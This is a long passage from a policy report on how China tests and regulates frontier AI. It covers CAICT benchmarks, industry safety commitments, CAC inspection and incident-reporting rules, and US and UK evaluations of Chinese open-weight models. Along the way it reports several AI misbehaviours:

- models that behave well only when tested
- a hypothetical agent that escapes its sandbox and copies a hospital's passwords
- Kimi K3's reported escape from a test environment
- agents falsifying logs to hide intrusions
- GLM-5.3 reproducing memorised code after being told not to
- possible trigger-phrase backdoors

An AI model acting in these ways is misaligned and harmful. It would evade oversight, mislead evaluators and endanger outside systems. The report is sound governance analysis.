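China clearly has people who can design tests for severe risks, but it is less certain that they work at the bodies an agreement would rely on. CAICT describes the tools for identifying and testing AI risks as seriously inadequate. In its January report, it lists the AIIA benchmark under content safety. For tests of whether a model has become dangerously capable, it cites American organisations such as METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

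CAICT's staff follow the foreign research closely. To catch models that behave well only during tests, they recommend misleading a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use. They also describe disguising a test for hidden abilities as a routine task, and monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Their examples all come from foreign groups, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and OpenAI, rather than from CAICT's own testing. CAICT could learn these methods, but its staff would need practice on models that behave deceptively.

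Capability tests would also need much more computing power than question-and-answer tests. If a model took ten seconds to answer each of CAICT's million test items, one copy would need about 2,800 hours, and 100 copies working at once would finish in a little over a day. If a cyberattack test had 50 exercises and the model made 150 eight-hour attempts at each, the test would take 60,000 hours, or 25 days with 100 copies running without a break. If three developers finished new models in the same month, the testers would have to run 300 copies at once or make some developers wait.

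CAICT and the other institutes do not appear to publish how much computing power they have for testing. They could rent more, or run the exercises on the developer's own machines. Using the developer's machines would be cheaper for the state, but the developer could then watch the test and learn which exercises its model was about to fail.

The most serious gap is the lack of access to unreleased models. CAICT's programme tests models that companies choose to register, and the published descriptions contain no requirement to register before release. The timetable also discourages pre-release testing. A developer that finished a model in September would have missed the June and July round, and waiting for another batch could give competitors a head start.

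Open-weight models ease the problem only after release, when it is too late to stop attackers from downloading them. The CAC gets access to models through filing, and it could pass that access on to CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory before release. The testers would also need permission to give the model tools and to train it further, which an ordinary test account does not allow.

A useful trial would test one unreleased Chinese model for cyberattack ability over several weeks, with the CAC requiring the developer to cooperate. It would show how many staff and computers the test needs, and whether the developer was willing to delay a launch until the testers finished.

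### CAICT tests the companies it organises

CAICT provides the AIIA's secretariat. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to a 2025 report on the cybersecurity site Anquan Neican. The alliance had more than 500 members in 2021, according to research cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. CAICT therefore helps run a group that includes many of the companies whose models it might have to fail.

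There is a good case for this arrangement. CAICT depends on companies' goodwill, and they are more likely to hand over a model to an institute they know. ChinAI suggests that work with the alliance is one reason CAICT's benchmark has lasted while others have lapsed. The companies' engineers also know how people misuse their products, which helps in writing realistic tests.

Cooperation can also lead to rules. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that the industry ministry guides the alliance, so the alliance's promises carry more weight than those of an ordinary trade body. In 2019 and 2020, alliance working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted an industry pledge. Singer argues that these recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that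 expects a voluntary test to become compulsory has a reason to take it early and influence its details.

The same closeness could make the test too easy. CAICT launched the benchmark with more than 30 organisations, and any of them that also develops models may know some of the questions in advance. The list of affiliations in *Chinese SafetyQA*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues, shows that CAICT built another benchmark, on knowledge of safety topics, with Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models that made up most of the July 2025 coding round. In its January report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for guidance and support.

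None of this proves that CAICT has softened a result. In the coding round it rated 11 of the 15 models as medium or high risk, which a tester under the companies' influence would be unlikely to do. But a bad grade does a company little harm when the results are anonymous or the test is voluntary. Under an agreement, a bad grade could delay a product worth billions of yuan, so companies would have much more reason to press CAICT for a lower danger level or another attempt.

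The arrangement is probably good enough for domestic product testing but not for a dangerous-capability evaluation. CAICT could reduce the problem while keeping its contacts with companies. Alliance members could suggest types of exercise, and a small team with no duties in the alliance could choose the actual exercises and keep them secret. The team would also send every score to the CAC, labeled with the model's name, so that CAICT could not quietly drop a bad result.

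As with the filing test, officials could also check for favouritism by comparing each company's scores on the shared questions with its scores on new, secret ones. If scores dropped much more for the companies that helped write the questions than for the others, those companies had probably prepared with the shared set.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an imperfect substitute. It has fewer ties to an industry alliance, but it builds its own models, which another institute would need to test. A company might also object to giving its unreleased model to a laboratory that could learn from it.

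### What happened to the AIIA commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to have red-teaming experts test their models before each release or update. They also promised to set up safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study frontier risks such as agents that people cannot control.

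The testing commitment prioritizes large models' general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in fields such as education, health care and law. It sets no level of cyberattack or biological capability at which a company must stop. Singer compares this with the commitments that developers from several countries made in Seoul in May 2024, which focus on setting such limits and planning for models that cross them. The Chinese text is more detailed on data security and, unlike the Seoul text, has a specific line on safety measures for open-source models.

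CAICT followed up on the commitments in July 2025, when 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying them out. In its January report, CAICT counted 43 typical practices among these companies, including red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. By then, 22 companies had signed. If each of the 18 had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. The 43 may be a selection, but the number suggests that many companies described how they were carrying out only some of the commitments.

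At a conference in Shanghai that same month, Yu and representatives of other institutes released a revised text, which added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from this second round. A reader objected in a comment on their article that the revised text was a plan for future work and that companies had not yet had a chance to sign it. The announcement on Anquan Neican describes institutes releasing the text, not companies signing it, so the reader may well be right, and DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it had lost interest.

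CAICT said at the time that it would use disclosure and test verification to make sure companies put the revised text into practice. The disclosures came first, and in January 2026 CAICT was still proposing tests to check them as something the industry could do in future, perhaps through supervised trials or cooperation with third parties. As far as CAICT's published work shows, the 43 practices are the companies' own descriptions of what they do.

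Checking a company's claim about its testing would be fairly simple. If a company said it tested every model before release, CAICT could pick its last three releases and ask for the dated test records and the model version used in each test. If the company agreed, CAICT could also repeat a few of the tests.

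## Inspecting developers and reporting incidents

Chinese regulators can demand information from any company that offers generative AI to the public, whereas CAICT can only ask a developer for its test records. An agreement would depend heavily on the regulators' power, because a filing contains only what a company told officials before launch, and someone has to inspect the company to find out whether it was true. The power is weakest over models that companies have not yet offered to anyone. So far, regulators have punished companies mainly over content and paperwork.

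### What an inspector can demand

The main inspection power is in Article 19 of the Interim Measures, the binding 2023 rules on generative AI. *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English text in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a provider under inspection to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give inspectors "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance".

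To check that a developer ran an agreed cyberattack test before launch, the CAC would have to rely mostly on Article 19's wording about technical and data support. Questions about training data would help only to show whether the developer had trained the model on the test exercises. Inspectors could reasonably ask for dated test logs and access to the version that took the test. But Article 19 does not mention entering an office, questioning staff or copying a model's parameters, and a company could argue about whether each request was "necessary". Few Chinese companies would argue with the CAC for long, but a foreign government reading the text would find no firm right to any of these things.

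Under Article 16, the authorities for the internet, economic planning, education, science, industry, public security, broadcasting and the press share the power to inspect, each within its own duties. CAICT is a research institute, so it cannot open an inspection. But Article 19 refers to "relevant bodies" that take part in assessments and inspections, so the CAC could probably bring CAICT's engineers along without a new law.

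Everyone who takes part must keep state and commercial secrets, and may not leak what they learn or "unlawfully provide" it to others. An inspector therefore could not simply forward a company's test logs to the US Commerce Department. The word "unlawfully" leaves room for sharing that Chinese law permits, so an agreement would need a legal basis in China for handing over evidence.

Article 21 refers regulators to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

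China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency. An article on AI in the amended law commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is binding, but it gives tasks to the government, so an inspector could not use it to demand a test log. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan. A company whose service earns 1 billion yuan a year would lose more than that from a four-day suspension.

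The joint policy on AI agents of May 2026 has broader aims but less legal force. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply measures such as "filing requirements, testing, and product recalls" (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). Recalls would be useful if a dangerous fault appeared after launch. But regulators are to apply these measures in accordance with existing laws, regulations and standards, so the power to order a recall has to come from one of those. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the policy "guidelines".

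The translated passage of the rules calls for the development of tools to discover, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, but it does not set a duty that a company could breach. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Standard, makes the rules sound stricter by describing them as requiring developers to improve their ability to do these things.

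The policy also grades agents by their setting and potential impact. Everyday entertainment and office work count as lower-risk fields, where companies mostly assess themselves. An office agent that writes software could count as lower-risk even if its underlying model can break into a network.

The rules on AI companions have a clearer trigger. According to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a companion service must undergo a CAC security assessment when it reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. App stores must verify compliance before they list the service. An agreement could also require assessments at a set threshold, but base it on another measure, such as the computing power used in training.

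### The enforcement record

The CAC can act against many services quickly. It said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. The targets included apps that cloned people's voices or faces without permission and services that had never filed. The CAC targeted unfiled services again in April 2026. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down an unfiled public service, particularly one that has many users or generates illegal content.

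Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an online news digest and a weak source, reports that the CAC has also acted against a large company, ByteDance, penalising its products CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Individuals can face criminal prosecution. Yin and colleagues report that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI chat service, is being prosecuted for pornographic content that the AI generated.

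None of these cases concerned a model's ability to attack a network or help someone make a weapon. China has no binding test for such abilities yet, so developers had no rule to break. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how strictly the CAC would enforce one. Removing an obscure app is also much easier than suspending the best model of a company that the government hopes will compete with OpenAI.

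Regulators would also have to find offenders differently. Users can complain about a service under Article 18 of the Interim Measures, app stores check their listings, and anybody can see that a video has no label. Users would not notice if a developer skipped a cyberattack test, so officials would have to inspect developers to find out.

People outside China could judge how well a testing agreement was being enforced partly from the penalties the CAC announced. If the CAC announced no penalties for late, missing or false tests in several years, it would be more likely that nobody was checking very hard than that every developer had complied perfectly.

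### Systems outside the Interim Measures

The Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads Article 2 as excluding research and internal applications.

| System | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot open to the public in mainland China | Yes |
| Model offered to that public through an API | Yes, Article 22 counts this as a service |
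| Model offered only to users abroad | No |
| Model that a company uses only internally | No |
| Research model that the public cannot use | No |
| Military model | No, unless somebody offers it to the public |
| Parameters posted for download, with no service | Unclear |

Most leading Chinese developers run a public chatbot and are therefore providers. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that regulators can examine how a company trained the model behind its service. But Article 19 covers inspections of "generative AI services", so it is doubtful whether inspectors could use it to examine a developer's next model while it is still in training. A company might use that model internally for months to write code or speed up its research, and during that time the model could be the most dangerous in the country without having a filing number.

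TC260 has begun to address the development stage. On 18 September 2026 it opened a consultation on how to develop agent systems securely, but the document is only a practice guide. Zhao also points out that no current Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

The Interim Measures have no exemption for the armed forces, but they cover only services offered to the public, which the army's models are not. An agreement meant to cover military systems would have to include them explicitly and name a body that could inspect them, which is unlikely to be the CAC.

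Zhao says that simply releasing a model's weights "may not clearly count" as providing a service to the public. If another company in China downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot, that company becomes a provider. It would have to answer an inspector's questions about training data, although it did not train the original model and may not know the answers. The original developer does know them but might have no duty to reply.

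These gaps matter less inside China than the text suggests, because the government can get a meeting with a developer whether or not Article 19 applies. They matter more to a foreign government, which can read a published rule but usually cannot find out what officials asked for in private.

### Did officials visit the laboratories?

Lee and Hedlin say in a single sentence that CAC and NDRC officials went to laboratories to discuss restricting releases. They give no source or date and do not name the laboratories.

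A July Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), supports part of Lee and Hedlin's account. According to the report, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings and the NDRC attended. This is good evidence that officials discussed restrictions with leading developers and that the NDRC was involved, but it does not confirm that the CAC took part or that anyone visited a laboratory. Lee and Hedlin may have had other meetings in mind.

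The government does not seem to have ordered companies to stop releasing open models at that point. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of Shanghai's AI conference in July, reports that the leaders of Chinese laboratories said they were under no government pressure to close their models. They had reasons to say this in public even if it was untrue, but Z.ai's behaviour is consistent with it. Z.ai had attended the meetings with officials, and in August it released GLM-5.3 with open weights. Ding and Anderson report that before the release it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems.

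Chinese experts were already discussing which models to hold back. In May, a group of legal scholars proposed sorting AI by sensitivity, according to Quartz (2026), which cited a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Routine open-source software would only need registration, intermediate tools would undergo security vetting, and developers would keep the most powerful systems inside China or not release them. Z.ai and Concordia AI have since developed a similar scheme for companies, which Lee and Hedlin suggest as a template. A "green" model is safe to publish in full. Developers release a "yellow" model in stages, to approved researchers or through an API while its weights are being evaluated, and hold back a "red" model until it is reviewed.

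The most visible result so far is the Ministry of Commerce's October draft on technology exports. It would add forty items, which ChinaTalk counts as 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions that would require a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that 23 of the forty concern AI. The draft would restrict exports of core technology for models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The restriction would apply only if the model also had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety.

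A limit on size is attractive because an official with access to a model could check its number of parameters in minutes, but size is only a rough guide to danger. A developer could tune a smaller model for hacking and stay below the limit, as long as the model did not also reach one of the top tens. The draft might not stop open-weight releases either, since the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI.

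It coincided with the cutbacks in cyber abilities at Tencent and Moonshot. The July meetings probably contributed to the October draft, although no published account shows a direct link. In early November, according to Ding and Anderson, an NDRC official said China was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers.

Private meetings have an advantage over Article 19 because they let officials discuss a model before the public has seen it. But none of these reports describes officials testing a model or reading a company's logs. Foreign governments learned of the July meetings from unnamed sources, and such sources are a poor basis for checking compliance with an agreement.

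The interim duty to register exports could create a better record. ChinaTalk says it has no precedent in earlier revisions of the list. The duty covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it, and passing control of it to a foreign owner. If the ministry decided that publishing weights on a foreign website also counts as an export, the register would list some of the models that the CAC's filing system misses.

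### An agent escapes

Suppose a private developer in Hangzhou is testing how well an unreleased agent can find software flaws. At nine in the morning the agent gets out of its test environment. By ten it has entered an American hospital group's network and copied some passwords, but changed nothing. The developer's engineers notice the strange traffic at noon.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did part of this when it got out of the British test environment, but Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

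The most relevant rules are the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) ranks them among the world's strictest. According to the English text in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, they apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. They therefore cover the Hangzhou company even though the public has never used its agent. In this respect they are broader than the Interim Measures.

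It is less clear that the escape counts as an incident. DLA Piper (2025) explains that an incident must harm networks, information systems or their data, and negatively affect the nation, society and the economy. Software defects are among the possible causes, so an escaped agent could qualify. But the passwords belonged to an American hospital group, and the drafters almost certainly meant harm to China. The only harm to the developer may have been a security flaw in its own test environment.

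The incident also has to be serious enough. The duty to report applies only above certain thresholds, as Woo and Chen (2026), in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, point out. A draft severity guide from December 2023, which may differ from the final one, gives examples for the highest of its grades:

- a complete outage of critical infrastructure for six hours or more
- a leak of more than 100 million people's personal information
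- direct economic losses of more than 100 million yuan

Lower grades require less damage, but all these examples involve harm that has already happened. The draft also has a general category for other incidents that pose a serious threat to national security. An official might well apply it here, since the United States could mistake the intrusion for an attack by the Chinese state. The engineers would have to guess at noon whether the category applies, while trying to stop the agent.

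The measures do not mention AI, model tests or attempted attacks, so a developer whose agent escapes but does no damage in China could make a good case for not reporting it. Article 14 of the Interim Measures would not require a report either. It makes providers report illegal content and users who break the law, but the Hangzhou agent had no users and acted on its own. TC260's 2025 guide on AI security incidents is voluntary.

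If the company does decide that it has to report, the deadline depends on who runs the network.

| Who runs the network | First report | Onward report to the national CAC | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | 1 hour, to the cybersecurity agency and the police | Half an hour | 1.5 hours |
| Body under a central government agency | 2 hours, to that agency's cyberspace office | 1 hour | 3 hours |
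| Anyone else, including a private developer | 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | 1 hour | 5 hours |

In the first two rows, the deadline for passing a report on applies only to the more serious grades of incident. The Hangzhou company would have until 4 p.m. to tell the Zhejiang provincial office, which would have until 5 p.m. to tell Beijing.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the three hours before noon do not count. A three-week delay in noticing the incident would not count either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

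The first report has to identify the company and the systems involved, and describe what happened, when, how far it spread and what the company has done about it. If the company cannot yet explain the cause or the likely further harm, it gets another 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the end of the incident. These requirements suit an ordinary hack, but if an agent escaped, the CAC would also want to know which model was running, what tools and passwords it had, and whether it had copied itself anywhere. The measures allow the CAC to require this information, but the form does not ask for it.

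The measures set up a hotline, 12387, and allow reports by website, email and fax. They do not mention CNCERT, the national emergency response team, but it would be the obvious body to trace the agent's route and look for other victims. CNCERT is helping to draft the mandatory agent standard, so its staff should know what an agent's logs ought to contain.

A state or military laboratory might report incidents through a different channel. Incidents that involve national security secrets follow separate rules set by the appropriate agency, and the CAC might learn of them late or not at all.

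The penalties give companies mixed incentives. A company that responds properly and reports on time may get a lighter penalty or none, while a company whose late or false report causes significant harm can expect a heavier penalty. This should encourage companies to report clear-cut incidents promptly. But the Hangzhou escape is ambiguous, and reporting it would invite officials to examine an unreleased model, so some managers would probably decide that nothing reportable had happened. An employee who disagreed could call the hotline, since the measures also encourage individuals to report major incidents.

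### From Beijing to Washington

The CAC knows about the escape at 5 p.m. Beijing time, which is 4 a.m. in Washington in November. The hospital group may not have noticed anything by then. The reporting measures do not require the CAC to inform a foreign government, and the two governments have not published a threshold for using their new incident channel.

Specialists interviewed by VOA expected different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hangzhou incident would require a warning under Triolo's threshold but not yet under Chan's.

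Triolo's threshold is better for this purpose, because somebody could use passwords copied in the morning to shut the hospitals down that night, and a warning sent after the shutdown would be of little use. His threshold would also produce many more notices, some of them trivial, but the governments could require an immediate call only while an agent was still active or held usable passwords, and a written notice within a few days for everything else.

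Triolo also said that both governments first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin agree that companies in neither country provide the information the channel would need. China is arguably closer to having such rules, because it already has deadlines, a hotline and a regulator to receive the reports. It could fill the most obvious gap by amending its existing incident measures to require developers to report any AI system that gains unauthorised access to a computer outside its test environment, wherever that computer is and whether or not it is damaged. This would be simpler than extending the Interim Measures to research, since the incident measures already apply to everyone who runs a network.

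The warning would have to tell the hospital group which addresses the agent used, which passwords it copied and whether it was still running. Beijing would also want to convince Washington that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the two could look identical from inside the hospital's network. A government whose spies were caught might also claim that an AI agent had escaped. The developer's logs could help establish whether the intrusion was deliberate, but they would contain commercial secrets, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

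A failure would be easiest to see from the victim's side. If the hospital group traced the intrusion to Hangzhou and American officials had heard nothing from China a week later, something in the Chinese system would have failed. The officials would not know whether the developer had missed the escape or hidden it, or whether the CAC had known and kept quiet.

The two governments could test the reporting route before a real incident. Each would ask one of its developers to report a fictional model escape, without warning the officials who relay such reports, and would record when the notice reached the other capital. The exercise would reveal no secrets about any model, and it would show whether officials in Washington respond at night.

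## Checking Chinese models from outside

The US government has published tests of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025. It runs the models on its own computers without asking the Chinese government. These tests give good evidence of what a published model can do, but much less evidence of whether its developer kept a promise.

### How a foreign government tests a Chinese model

CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which published the weights on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, the agency downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled. Before running its own tests, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy was working properly.

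Z.ai could not see the questions, know who was asking them, or substitute a better-behaved model. Such testing is also cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

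CAISI combines many test results into one score using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and gives an even chance when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. To express a gap in months, it compares the Chinese model's release date with those of American models of similar ability.

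### What the tests have found

CAISI began by evaluating several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. That November, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The following spring, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found that it had become the most capable Chinese model.

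V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test written by CAISI, they scored 44 and 78 percent. DeepSeek may have trained its model on problems like the public ones, but the scores alone do not prove this, because PortBench also uses a different kind of task (rewriting a program in another language).

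The joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July focused on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. In "The Last Ones", the model has to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

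| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier put GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between models may mean little.

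Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. A real company would be harder to attack, because the practice network had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

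UK AISI's own July study tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. On the simulated network it only matched a model almost seven months older, though UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, the institute measured gaps of six to ten months between open-weight models and the frontier.

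The newest American government assessment is of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI published it on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, and about four months behind leading American systems.

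| Tester | Chinese model | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |

Private testers disagree more. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In November an Israeli company, A Security, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five American models at finding planted flaws in web applications (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). The government results are a better guide to how the most capable models compare, because A Security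 ran every model inside its own four-agent attack system, which may have narrowed the differences, and the American models included Google's small Flash model.

A model can also do well on a test because it has memorised the answer. The security firm Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce existing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined in one test.

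A fixed exercise is more useful for enforcing an agreement than a lag in months, because a model four months behind a very dangerous one may be dangerous too. If the two governments had banned the publication of any model that could complete "The Last Ones", Kimi K3's single success would have shown that it was over the limit. If it had failed ten times, it might still have been over the limit, since ten attempts can easily miss a rare success.

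### Chinese objections, and some better ones

No detailed Chinese rebuttal of CAISI's or UK AISI's methods seems to have appeared. Some Chinese criticism of American work on the subject concerns its motives. In September the journal Wenhua Zongheng translated a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The introduction to *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) said that the report did not represent objective fact and that the supposed threats served to lobby for the suppression of China.

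A Chinese engineer could make more specific complaints. DeepSeek cannot check its score on PortBench, because the questions are secret. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

CAISI did use that prompt, and it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results. This is reasonable protection against bias, although Beijing would still be asked to trust part of the US Commerce Department. The agency's new name is unlikely to build that trust. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

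### What a downloaded model cannot show

Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

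Outsiders could see the two-week delay but not what Z.ai did during it, and testing the weights afterwards does not reveal much about that. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic later found that fairly simple techniques got past the safeguards, but Z.ai might have known this and released the model anyway.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a model in January, uses it privately to write code, and publishes it in July. CAISI tests the model, finds that it matches an American one released in March, and reports a lag of four months. But the Chinese model existed two months before the American release. American companies also hold models back, so the real gap between the two countries' laboratories could be larger or smaller than the reported one.

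More testing could reassure Washington only up to a point. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans still worry that the benchmarks miss a secret advantage. Qian considers this mostly a psychological problem, and it may be, but tests of published models can't rule out a hidden one.

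The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. An agreement might limit training compute. For ordinary language models, engineers estimate this as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model, but not the tokens it was trained on. With 40 billion parameters in use, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and training on 30 trillion would take about 7.2 × 10²⁴. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁴, an inspector could not tell from the file alone whether the developer had complied.

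The weights also don't show whose data the developer used. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models by distillation, training one model on another's answers (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a similar accusation in a joint report on 20 November. A Chinese model that answers like an American one is grounds for suspicion, but it may have learned to do so from the many texts on the internet written by American models. The American companies' records of who queried their systems would be better evidence.

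The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The committee's report is a political document arguing for an American alternative, but this technical point is sound. A developer could train a model to write flawed code only when a request contains a particular phrase, and a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably never trigger the behavior.

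### If China closes its strongest models

A developer that keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers can watch for attackers, ban users or withdraw the model. UK AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options with an open release. A closed model would also suit the CAC, because the regulator could order one company to suspend one service.

The same change would take away most of the evidence described above. A foreign tester would have to use the company's service, if the company offered it abroad. The company could read the questions, recognise the tester and secretly give it a safer version. Testers could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and could not retest the same version a year later.

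The Kimi K3 assessment gives some idea of the loss. The two agencies published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the weights were due to be released. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only selected cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 once it had the weights.

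If China agreed to a US request to keep dangerous models out of attackers' hands, the United States would be less able to see whether the models were dangerous. This may already be happening on a small scale, with the release restrictions that companies and ministries have discussed since the summer. A complete switch to closed models looks unlikely for now. Xi Jinping committed China to open-source models at the Shanghai AI conference in July, according to The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI*, and Chinese companies gain users abroad by offering free models.

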